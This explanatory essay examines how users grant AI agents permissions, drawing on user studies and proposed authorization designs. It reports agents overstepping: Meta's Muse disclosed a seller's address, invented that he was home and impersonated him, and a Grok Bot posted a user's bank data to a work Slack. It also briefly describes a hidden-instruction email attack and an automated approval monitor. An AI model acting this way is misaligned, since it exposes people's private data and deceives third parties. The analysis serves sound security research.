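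ChatGPT has changed since these tests. In June, the researchers found no way to approve its actions in advance, but OpenAI now describes both a setting and a button for doing so. Some of this difference could be due to the researchers' accounts, since not every account gets every option. The new options address the complaint about constant prompts. "Allow low-risk actions" is a sensible middle option, though users must rely on OpenAI's judgment of what is low-risk. But the new options also add standing permission to ChatGPT's chat mode, which had lacked it. Muse and dots came out after the walkthroughs, so the experience of one of Muse's first users is useful evidence, even though it is a single case.

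### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, the Toronto content creator whose address Muse gave to a buyer, told Sataua he went into it "like a guinea pig". The Guardian also spoke to the buyer, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's report.

On 24 September, according to Muse, Robb entered his address as the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it showed him "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line".

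That Saturday, a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse immediately replied that it was, settled a price with him and sent him the address. Several hours later, Usman texted that he had arrived with his wife and daughter. Muse answered that Robb was there too. Nobody came out, and Usman gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology in Robb's name for having been tied up. Robb hadn't seen any of these messages and didn't know about Usman.

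Usman thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Robb himself first wrote to Usman a day later, to explain that an AI had taken over Robb's Marketplace account. Robb had assumed that Muse's messages would carry a label, since Meta owns Muse, Marketplace and Messenger. But he said, "It's almost imitating me." Any claim Usman may have against Robb or Meta is separate from what Robb permitted.

David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave Meta's first public reply before the company had investigated. He offered to help, and said Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out at the time that his reply didn't explain Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded a permission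 either.

After talking to Singleton, Robb passed on a fuller explanation that "Allow Always" had let Muse answer all his future Marketplace messages using the information he had provided, including his address. Meta told him it would make this clearer. But Muse had written to Robb that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the automatic replies as permission to send buyers his address, and that it had never asked for his consent.

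These explanations conflict on whether the permission covered the address. Meta is in a better position to know how its setting works. Muse's message came from a language model answering an upset user, and such models often agree with whatever complaint they receive. But Muse's version seems to describe what Robb did more accurately. He took two separate steps, and he says he didn't mean either one to let Muse share his address with potential buyers.

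| What Muse did | Could it, with its access to his messages? | Did "Allow Always" cover it, on Meta's explanation? | Did Robb want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the keyboard was available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted an offer | Yes | Apparently | Only after checking with him |
| Gave out his address | Yes | Yes | Not without his approval |
| Said he was there | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The last row is doubtful because Robb never told Muse that he was at home. If the permission was to answer messages with information he had provided, then even Meta's broad reading didn't cover a statement Muse had made up or the excuse in the apology. The access still allowed both, since Marketplace has no way to check whether a message is true.

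Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He says it gave the address to five people. The new instruction evidently didn't stop what the earlier permission had allowed. If Robb had been able to remove the address from what Muse could see, or require approval for every reply, he wouldn't have had to rely on the model to follow his instruction.

Like the buttons on Ana's prompt, Robb's two let him choose only how long his permission would last. Neither label mentioned the other decisions involved in selling a keyboard, such as what price to take and when a stranger may come to the door. On Dougherty's evidential account of consent, whether Robb consented to what Muse did depends largely on the rest of the prompt. If it explained that Muse would close deals and give out the address, Robb's private belief wouldn't narrow what he had permitted. If it added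 only that Muse would reply to buyers, his reading was at least as natural as Meta's.

It also matters what Meta could have learned by asking, and Singleton's statement shows that the company had already investigated similar reports. Even if Muse followed its permissions each time, those reports suggest that some users didn't realize what they had permitted. Meta therefore has a reason to interpret the button narrowly, or at least to have Muse check before it gives an address to a stranger.

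Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so it wasn't limited to another company's scopes. It could have created separate scopes for answering questions, accepting offers, and giving out an address.

### The bank report

Shane Mac, who runs a software company, gave his agent narrower access and clearer instructions than Robb did, and it still exposed his private information. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), citing Business Insider's report, describes how Mac set up a personal "CFO" agent to send him a monthly summary of his finances. The agent's access to his bank was read-only. Mac instructed it to share the summary with nobody else and to post it in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat for his agents.

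On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack workspace. The report listed his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses that month. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) adds, based on Mac's screenshots, that the expenses included septic tank drains for a gym he was building in a barn. The post appeared under Mac's name, and his head of product messaged him, assuming he had meant to share the company's bank balance.

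The agent was a Grok Bot, and xAI advertises that Bots share a cloud computer so that jobs don't stall. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) also links the leak to this shared computer. Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, but Heaton explains that all of them used the same connections. The finance agent could therefore post to Slack too.

The agent stayed within each grant. It only read data at the bank, and it posted to Slack as Mac, as it was allowed to. "Read-only" correctly described the agent's access to the bank, but it didn't limit where the agent could send what it had read. Only Mac's instruction set that limit, and the agent broke it, apparently by confusing two similar names. Robb's instructions, by contrast, had left a gap that Meta filled by reading "Allow Always" broadly.

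Sharing connections also creates many more routes for information to travel between services. Suppose a user has four agents with two connections each, and every service allows both reading and writing. If the agents keep their connections separate, each has 2 × 1 = 2 routes, which makes 8 in total. If they pool them, any agent can use 8 × 7 = 56. A read-only bank account reduces both figures because information can't enter it, but in Mac's case the information only had to leave. Mac presumably thought about which services each agent needed, but this had little effect on what each agent could reach.

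A runtime prompt might have prevented the post, but only if Mac had read it carefully. A request to post the monthly report to "Exec-team" would have looked almost right to someone expecting "My Personal Exec Team". If he had approved the first report with an "Always allow" button, later ones could have gone to the same place without another prompt.

The same kind of mistake could put company information into a personal chat. Heaton warns that staff can connect a personal agent to their work email with one click, and that most Microsoft 365 setups don't block this. Mac responded by disconnecting Google, his calendars, his bank and his payments, which also ended the monthly reports.

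## Do people set the limits they would want?

Robb and Mac each found out what their agents could do only after the agents had done it. Two cases can't show how common this is. Several studies have compared the access people grant with the access they say they want, and the oldest predates consumer agents.

### Apps people forgot they had linked

For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 432 people in spring 2021 what they remembered about linking outside apps to their Google accounts. Such apps get access through the same kind of OAuth grant that now connects an agent to a mailbox. Later, 214 of these people took a second survey and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps with access to their account, so the researchers could compare their memories with their actual grants.

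In the first survey, 52% remembered giving an app access. Of those who said they hadn't or weren't sure, 95 returned for the second survey, and 52 of them had done so. Overall, 143 of the 214 had at least one linked app. The median was three, and one person had 49. The second survey asked each of them about up to three of their apps. A third had at least one app among these that they couldn't recall authorizing, and about half had at least one that they hadn't known could access data in their account. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were unhappy to learn that it still had access.

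People worried most about a permission to see their "personal info", with 39% at least moderately concerned. They worried less about a permission to read, send and permanently delete all their Gmail, though it could do far more damage. This was partly because they thought the app needed it. They had presumably installed a mail app to handle their mail, whereas few could see why a game needed their personal information. A few also assumed that Google had checked the app. "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," one wrote. Ana could easily assume the same about an agent when the consent screen carries her mail company's name.

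About 80% of people with linked apps said they rarely or never reviewed them. After seeing their own list, 95% of participants wanted a reminder at least once a year. Participants who wanted to change which data an app could reach were 5.8 times more likely to want it removed. Some might have kept the app with narrower access, but the survey asked only whether to keep or remove it, which was roughly the choice Google offered.

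The extension's list is better evidence than what people said about themselves. In the survey, 83% claimed to consider an app's security before granting access, but Balash and colleagues warn that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Two thirds of the participants were under 35, and all the accounts were with Google. The list also shows only what access people granted, not whether an app ever used it in a way they would have refused.

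### What people would let an assistant share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about what data the assistant could pass to a tool, such as a travel booking service, to carry out a request. They could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, not share it but be asked next time, or never share it. In five questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need, and they warned participants throughout that the assistant might collect too much.

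People chose "always share" 56% of the time for entertainment but only 22% of the time for finance. Choices also varied within a context. For travel, 44% of answers let the assistant always use the calendar, but only 18% let it always use the cloud drive to fetch passport scans and visa records. A single setting for "travel" would therefore have been wrong for many of the people who chose it.

Wu and colleagues counted an answer as over-permissioning if it shared data the task didn't need, and as under-permissioning if it withheld data the task did need. Nobody got every item right, and only 19% got at least nine in ten right. Sharing too much was the more common error. People erred partly because they didn't know what a task required. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, and still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly saw that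 it didn't.

Withholding data may be a deliberate choice rather than an error. People refused to share a child's name in 65% of cases and passport information in 54%. The tool might not work without these details, but someone can reasonably prefer to type in a passport number herself or give up on the booking. The researchers' measure compares each answer with what the tool needs, so it can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate limit. Sharing too much is easier to call a mistake, since the person gives up privacy without helping the task.

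The assistant's errors made people more cautious. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17% on questions with only necessary data to 26% on questions where the assistant also asked for something unnecessary. With a real agent, a user may not see the mistake that would make her cautious. Robb, for example, didn't see the mistake until a buyer had come to his door.

### When software predicts the answer

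Since people can't answer a prompt for every piece of data, Wu and colleagues built a model that combines two methods to predict their answers. One gives a language model a person's earlier choices, along with facts such as age and attitude to privacy. The other, collaborative filtering, uses the decisions of people who have made similar choices. The combined model was right 85.1% of the time.

Over a hundred decisions, that means about 15 errors. The two kinds of error have different consequences, so it helps to separate them. In the test data, people had allowed sharing in 69 cases out of 100 and refused it in 31. The model wrongly refused 14.8% of the first group and wrongly allowed 15.2% of the second:

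- 69 × 0.148 ≈ 10 cases in which it withholds data the person would have shared
- 31 × 0.152 ≈ 5 cases in which it shares data the person would have withheld

The ten wrong refusals are mostly a nuisance, since the agent can ask the user, but the five wrong approvals may be impossible to reverse. Errors also cluster by person. The model made none for 13% of people, but its accuracy averaged only 70% for the fifth who were hardest to predict. If errors were independent, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row would be 0.851¹⁰, or about 20%. Accuracy was only 59% for payment details, which are among the data people care about most, though there the model usually erred by refusing.

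On the same data, always guessing "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, so it was no more accurate than always guessing "allow". Adding the person's choices on one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy reached 94.4%, but it was confident about just 26% of requests. In a hundred decisions, it would make one or two errors and leave 74 to the person.

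The 85.1% figure also leaves out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, although about 55% of all answers included a request to be asked again. A product that used the model for everything would decide for people who had asked to decide for themselves.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that Ana would give a dentist her phone number. If she never agreed to let software answer for her, she hasn't consented. Similarly, a doctor who is 85% sure that a patient would accept a biopsy still has to ask. On Dougherty's account, a prediction could at most be evidence of how far Ana's consent extends, and here she hasn't given any consent. Collaborative filtering is an even weaker basis for consent because it relies partly on what other people allowed.

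But if Ana turned the predictions on, knowing roughly how they work, she has delegated the decision and can authorize the disclosure without having thought about it. It is harder to say whether her delegation covers a wrong prediction. Someone who hires a bookkeeper accepts that there will be mistakes, but hasn't given permission for each one. The answer would depend partly on whether she had been told to expect about five unwanted disclosures in a hundred decisions, and whether she could exclude her medical records.

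Predicting a refusal is less of a problem, because an agent doesn't need Ana's consent to leave her data alone. Software can act on a predicted "no" and ask her when it predicts a "yes" to something sensitive. This saves her less effort, since she still has to answer some questions.

### Rules written in advance

A user could instead state her limits before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. In August 2026, each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting mail to wrapping up trip plans. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested or reading private messages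 to fill in details.

Yan compared three designs, all of which described the actions in the same plain language:

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the 44 participants, including all seven overreach actions.
- In the third, 35 people set a rule for each of four categories before the day began: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

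| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Runtime prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences among the actions, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people who had a model review actions first (3.2 to 25.8). Those differences amount to about 1.4 and 1.0 more overreach actions allowed per person. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the other two groups didn't block more overreach by refusing everything. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they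 didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

### Why the rules did not protect people better

Participants used most of their rules to put off the decision until the agent tried to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules turned the other 199 into runtime prompts, of which people approved 133. The protection an "ask" rule gives therefore depends entirely on how the person responds to the prompt.

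People with their own rules were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions once they saw a prompt:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules, when set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
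| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These approvals account for the whole gap. If people with their own rules had approved prompted actions at the same rate as the group that reviewed every action by hand, they would have let through about 81 of the 199. Adding the 15 actions that ran automatically gives 96, so they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the other group did.

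Some difference in approval rates is expected, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompts. But this can't explain all of it. Even if everyone who didn't get a prompt would have refused, the approval rate among all 35 would have been 54% for the insurance and 43% for reading bank transactions, compared with 35% for both in the first group. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since people with rules saw fewer prompts. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that the system had already screened whatever reached them. Yan's data can't confirm this, because participants weren't asked why they approved.

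Their choice of "ask" is easier to understand. Three of the four categories contained both required and unwanted actions, so "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport and "always spend money" would have led the agent to buy the lounge pass. A person who foresees this has good reason to put off the decision. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything they needed. Still, 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what would come up that day, and Yan suggests that keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

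Even people with firm views often didn't set rules that matched them. Before the day began, everyone answered two questions about each category, such as whether the assistant should buy an optional extra on its own. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "allow" or "never" to both questions about a category, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

### Whether the approvals were mistakes

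Yan measured whether an action went beyond the task, not whether the person minded. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, and many probably thought it was a good idea. A person who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and clicks "Allow" has more clearly consented to that purchase than Ana has to the message to her manager. On this view, some of the overreach became authorized when people approved it.

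People's earlier answers suggest that the permissions they give don't always match what they want. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted someone to approve or reject an overreach action like one they had earlier said the assistant should never take. People approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked through. Writing rules also brought outcomes no closer to people's earlier preferences than having a model review the actions first. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company that judged its permission settings by user satisfaction would not have noticed the difference in protection.

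The model's review had a similar weakness. It flagged every overreach action, but participants still approved 46% of those actions, even though they knew that the model would ask when it was unsure.

Several features of the study limit these results. Participants worked through a scripted day in about 11 minutes, with none of their own money or messages at risk. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people for the rules group only, and 19 of its 35 members came from this second round. Results were similar among the randomized participants alone, where the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the first group and 19.0 less than the second, but only 16 of these participants had set rules. In the full sample, the rules group's difference from the approve-everything group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons,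 but its difference from the model-review group did not (p = 0.068). The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. It used only four broad categories, so it doesn't test whether people would commit to more specific ones.

### Approval rates in agents people use

Most published figures on real approvals come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A plan describes what the agent is about to do in terms a programmer cares about, while a single command may mean little by itself. Programmers may also reject a plan because they want it improved, without seeing any danger in it.

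A 97% approval rate would be right if 97% of the requests were acceptable. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

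Yan's participants had no software background, but they did far better than Anthropic's testers when they approved every action themselves. They had been told that supervising the assistant was their job, and they read sentences such as "Read your private messages". Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and had to spot the danger in the text of a command. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a consumer who glances at a prompt while cooking dinner may behave more like a tester than like someone paid to supervise.

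Programmers also stop prompts from appearing at all. By June 2026, nearly half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how much they trust it, how much risk they perceive, and how much time and energy they have. People may therefore check an agent less as they gain experience with it, whether or not they have a good idea of what it might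 do.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people will therefore delegate their approvals without choosing to, unless they change the setting.

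The reviewer makes its own mistakes about consent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it could treat a request to clean up some code changes as permission to overwrite a project's history. Robb and Meta also disagreed about whether the user had consented.

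### Simulated users and real ones

Testing every permission design on people is slow, so some researchers use simulated users. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permission decisions. They implemented six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input greatly improved privacy and security, and AI help with the decisions could reduce users' effort. No design was best in every situation, and performance depended on whether the simulated user grew tired of prompts.

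One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, when only the user may know whether the sender is a relative. If she approves the reply, a rule allowing answers to anyone who asks about family events would allow more than she meant to.

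Synthetic users are good for finding out what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, but much less reliable for finding out how people do behave. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models descriptions of 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, and asked the models to answer privacy questions as those people would. The best model matched the real answer 40.4% of the time. Larger models and more reasoning barely helped, and people with a lot of experience of AI were the hardest to simulate.

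This result doesn't contradict the permission model's 85.1% accuracy. Flemings and Annavaram's models usually chose among four or five answers and weren't given the person's earlier decisions in the same study, while Wu and colleagues' model chose between two and had a record to learn from. Flemings and Annavaram also found that people's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best guide to what they would share. Asking Ana at setup how much she values her privacy would therefore reveal less than she might expect about which emails she wants an agent to read.

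Each kind of evidence lacks something that another has. Balash and colleagues knew exactly which grants people had made but not what the apps had done with them. Wu and colleagues learned what people say they want in many situations, but none had real consequences. Yan watched the same person state a preference, set a rule and answer a prompt, but only for one invented day. Anthropic's records come from real work, but they don't show what a programmer understood when she clicked.

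People mostly say they want the agent to ask them. More than half of the answers in Wu and colleagues' study included a request to be asked again, as did 81% of the rules in Yan's. But many people turn the questions off once they are using an agent for real work. Anthropic's figures on this cover programmers, a different group from the people in the two studies, but the same thing could happen to anyone whose agent asks often enough.

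A study of consumer agents could borrow the method Wijesekera and colleagues used with phones. Volunteers would use an agent with their own accounts for a month, then mark the actions they would have stopped. Researchers could check each marked action against the provider grant, the approval setting and any prompt the person had answered. That would show how often unwanted actions happened because people granted too much access, chose too loose a setting, or clicked "Allow" on a request they hadn't read carefully.

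## Can a permission be fitted to the task?

Most of Yan's categories were too broad to separate the actions a task needed from those it didn't. A task-fitted permission would allow only the actions, amounts and recipients that one task needs. For Ana, it would let the agent see her calendar for next week, exchange emails with dentists, add one appointment and pay one deposit of up to $40. Researchers and payment companies have proposed several ways to build such a permission. The proposals differ mainly in who writes the limits and who checks them.

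### Limits inside the OAuth request

The most conservative proposal keeps OAuth and puts more detail into the request. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds structured data instead of the simple label used for a scope. A request can then specify, for example, a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards, issued the extension in 2023 as RFC 9396.

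Suppose Ana's agent has found a practice called Harbor Dental. Its request to her wallet company might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "deposit_payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "payee": "Harbor Dental",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "40.00"},
  "maxPayments": 1,
  "expires": "2026-12-11T23:59:00Z"
}
```

If Ana approves, the wallet company attaches these details to the token and can refuse a payment of $41, a second payment or a payment to anyone else. But of the fields in these details, only `type` and `actions` come from RFC 9396. The standard defines a few others, such as one for the kind of data, but none for a maximum amount or an expiry date. The wallet company would have to define those itself and decide how to show them to Ana. Her agent can't add a limit the company hasn't defined, because the server must refuse any request containing a type or field it doesn't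 recognize.

Careless requests can also allow more than the developer meant. An object covers every combination of the values it lists, so one that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data allows both actions on both kinds of data. An agent that needs to read Ana's mail and write to her calendar should therefore send two separate objects, even if one company runs both services. There is no standard way to compare two requests, so each service needs its own rules for deciding whether a new request goes beyond what Ana has already approved.

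An agent using a new service also has to find out which fields the service accepts. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a draft from January, points out that RFC 9396 gives no way to do this and proposes that services publish their formats in machine-readable form. The February version would also let a service that refuses a call send back the exact permission the agent is missing, which the agent could then request. Ana would get a precise prompt, but it would be based on the call the agent attempted, so an attempt to pay the wrong dentist would produce an equally precise prompt.

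Both versions are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews them. The draft by Chen and colleagues on agent authorization is at an even earlier stage. It collects use cases and gaps but does not yet define a protocol. Of these documents, only RFC 9396 is a proposed standard.

Sharma and colleagues object that a rich request needs concrete values when the user approves it, so a task with many steps requires many approvals. This is a minor problem for Ana's deposit, which is a single payment at the end, but a bigger one for the search, where she could get a new request for every dentist the agent wants to write to.

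### Deriving the permission from the request

Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's own request as the permission. Submitting a task authorizes whatever calls it takes to carry the task out faithfully, and no others. It works like this:

1. Ana writes her task and signs the text digitally, so the agent can't change it.
2. Each service receives the signed text, along with a list of the tools available at all the services.
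3. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The service never runs this program.
4. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines each call the service should expect. The researchers call this part a "slice".
5. When the agent uses a tool, the service returns the result in a signed "envelope" that records the value and how it came about.
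6. The agent attaches these envelopes to its later calls. The next service checks the signatures, works out what the values should be, and accepts the call only if they match its slice. Otherwise it asks Ana.

Her wallet company's slice might look like this, if the dentist's booking system has a tool that states the deposit:

```
let deposit = Clinic.getDeposit(visit)
assert deposit <= 40
Wallet.pay(Ana, Clinic.account, deposit)
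```

If the clinic's signed answer is $25, the wallet company accepts a payment of $25 to that clinic. A payment of $26 leads to a prompt, even though it is under her limit. This permission is narrower than the structured grant above, which would have allowed any amount up to $40.

The example depends on the clinic having such a tool. If the dentist states the deposit in an email, the agent has to read the amount from it, and PAuth treats anything a language model works out as a value that no call can match. The wallet company would then ask Ana to approve the payment. Her agent can avoid this prompt by finding the details first, rewriting the task as "Pay a $25 deposit to Harbor Dental" with the new details highlighted, and having her sign that version. She still has to decide before the payment, but she knows the dentist and the price when she does.

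Email is harder because the agent composes each message itself. By the same rule, the mail company would presumably ask Ana about every message to a dentist. That would also stop the message to her manager, but it would bring back the interruptions that led her to click "Allow always".

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel, office and workplace chat tasks, and added some for shopping. Of the 100 original tasks, 71 went through without a prompt. The other 29 lacked details, such as the new amount in a request to update a rent payment. After the researchers filled these in, all 100 went through. PAuth also caught all 634 calls that departed from the task, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition.

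The PAuth paper describes these 634 calls as blocked, meaning that the service would ask the user about them. No users took part in the test, so we don't know how many of the calls people would have refused. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action by hand still let about 40% of the overreach through. PAuth's prompts are rarer and name the detail that doesn't fit, so they should be easier to judge, but that would need testing.

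The figure of 71 is probably the better guide to everyday use, though real requests may well be vaguer than a benchmark's, as Ana's is. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume a clear task. That assumption is fair in a criticism of OAuth, but a consumer product has to deal with both problems.

Translation can also drop part of a clear request. In one test task, a user asks for a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice finds the first recent incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund to whoever sent it. It doesn't check that the sender is a friend, presumably because the bank has no record of the user's friends. If a stranger had sent the same amount, the bank could allow a refund to the stranger without asking. Two of the researchers had checked all 100 sets of slices by hand and judged them faithful. They argue that a wrong translation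 will nearly always cause an unnecessary prompt rather than an unwanted payment. That is plausible, but this slice could cause an unwanted payment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an attacker who manipulates the prompt could obtain broader permission than the user intended. Signing the text protects it only after Ana has approved it, so she has to read it carefully whenever the agent has helped write it. The paper also says the field has no agreed way to judge such systems, and recommends that researchers measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

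PAuth also reduces users' privacy. A service needs the task description to check a call against it, and in the tested version every connected service received the full text. If Ana mentions that she needs the dental work done before chemotherapy, her wallet company will learn about the chemotherapy.

### Finding the smallest sufficient set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to choose the fewest existing scopes that a task needs. The system sits between the agent and the services, holds the user's real credentials, and initially allows nothing. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates which scopes the plan requires, asks the user for any she hasn't granted, and then checks each call.

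The calculation is needed because several scopes often permit the same call. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. Let Sᵢ be the scopes that permit the i-th call in the plan, and let xₛ be 1 if MiniScope requests scope s and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope then chooses the values of x that

minimize Σ cost(s) · xₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes in Sᵢ, for every call i.

MiniScope's solver measures each scope by the number of different methods it permits. For Ana's mail, it would presumably choose `gmail.send` and `gmail.readonly`. Language models asked to make the same choice found the best set only 70–83% of the time, and open-source models only 20–34%. The solver also found six real connectors with more access than they needed.

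The prompt offers "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Don't allow". The session option is useful because the permission expires when the conversation ends, so Ana doesn't have to remember to revoke it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the type of user.

MiniScope can catch an attack that needs a new kind of access. In one example, an email contains hidden instructions to delete it after replying, and the user gets an unexpected request for permission to delete her mail. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope can't distinguish between calls within one scope, so once Ana has allowed the agent to send email, MiniScope won't stop the message to her manager.

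A task may have no single smallest set of permissions, as with the scopes for reading Ana's drafts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found this in about 30% of tasks generated from Microsoft's permission tables and 3% of those generated from Google's. For example, an agent that needs to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could get a scope that permits 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that permits 565 methods across more services. MiniScope's rule would select the first because it permits fewer methods. A user who worries more about damage than snooping would prefer the second. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Because the tasks came from the tables rather than real use, these percentages don't show how often a consumer's agent would face such a choice.

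*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) makes permissions more fine-grained. Each application arranges its data as a tree, and a permission pairs one part of the tree with an action. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days. Ana could let her agent read `Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(7)` and the four days after it, and create entries on those days. Because "create" is separate from "write", the agent could add her visit but not move or delete her other appointments.

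Before each call, AC4A subtracts what Ana has granted from what the call needs:

Remaining = Need − Have.

AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call needs. If the agent needs 7 to 11 December but has permission only for 7 to 9 December, AC4A refuses the whole call because the 10th and 11th aren't covered. The same approach can restrict an agent to parts of a web page, which would help if Ana's dentist only takes bookings through a website.

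AC4A relies on each application to correctly identify the data a call touches, and on the user to grant the right permissions. Even accurate permissions can give an agent more information than they appear to. If an entry for next Tuesday is marked as weekly, an agent that can see only next week also learns about the Tuesdays that follow. Someone also has to decide how to divide each application's data. A calendar splits naturally into days, but a mailbox could be split by sender, date or subject. A useful limit for Ana's task would be "messages from dentists", which the mail company may have no reliable way to recognize.

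### Telling the service who sent the agent

None of these methods necessarily shows a service that it is dealing with an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent carry three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, states what the user has authorized the agent to do and until when. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can include an address where a service can check whether she has revoked it.

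With these tokens, Ana's mail company could log a message as written by her agent while it was looking for a dentist, and the dentist could check that the agent really represents her. Usman, the keyboard buyer, might have learned before driving to Robb's house that he was dealing with Muse. But a delegation token mostly provides information, so a service that receives one for "booking a dentist" still has to decide whether an email to an employer fits that description.

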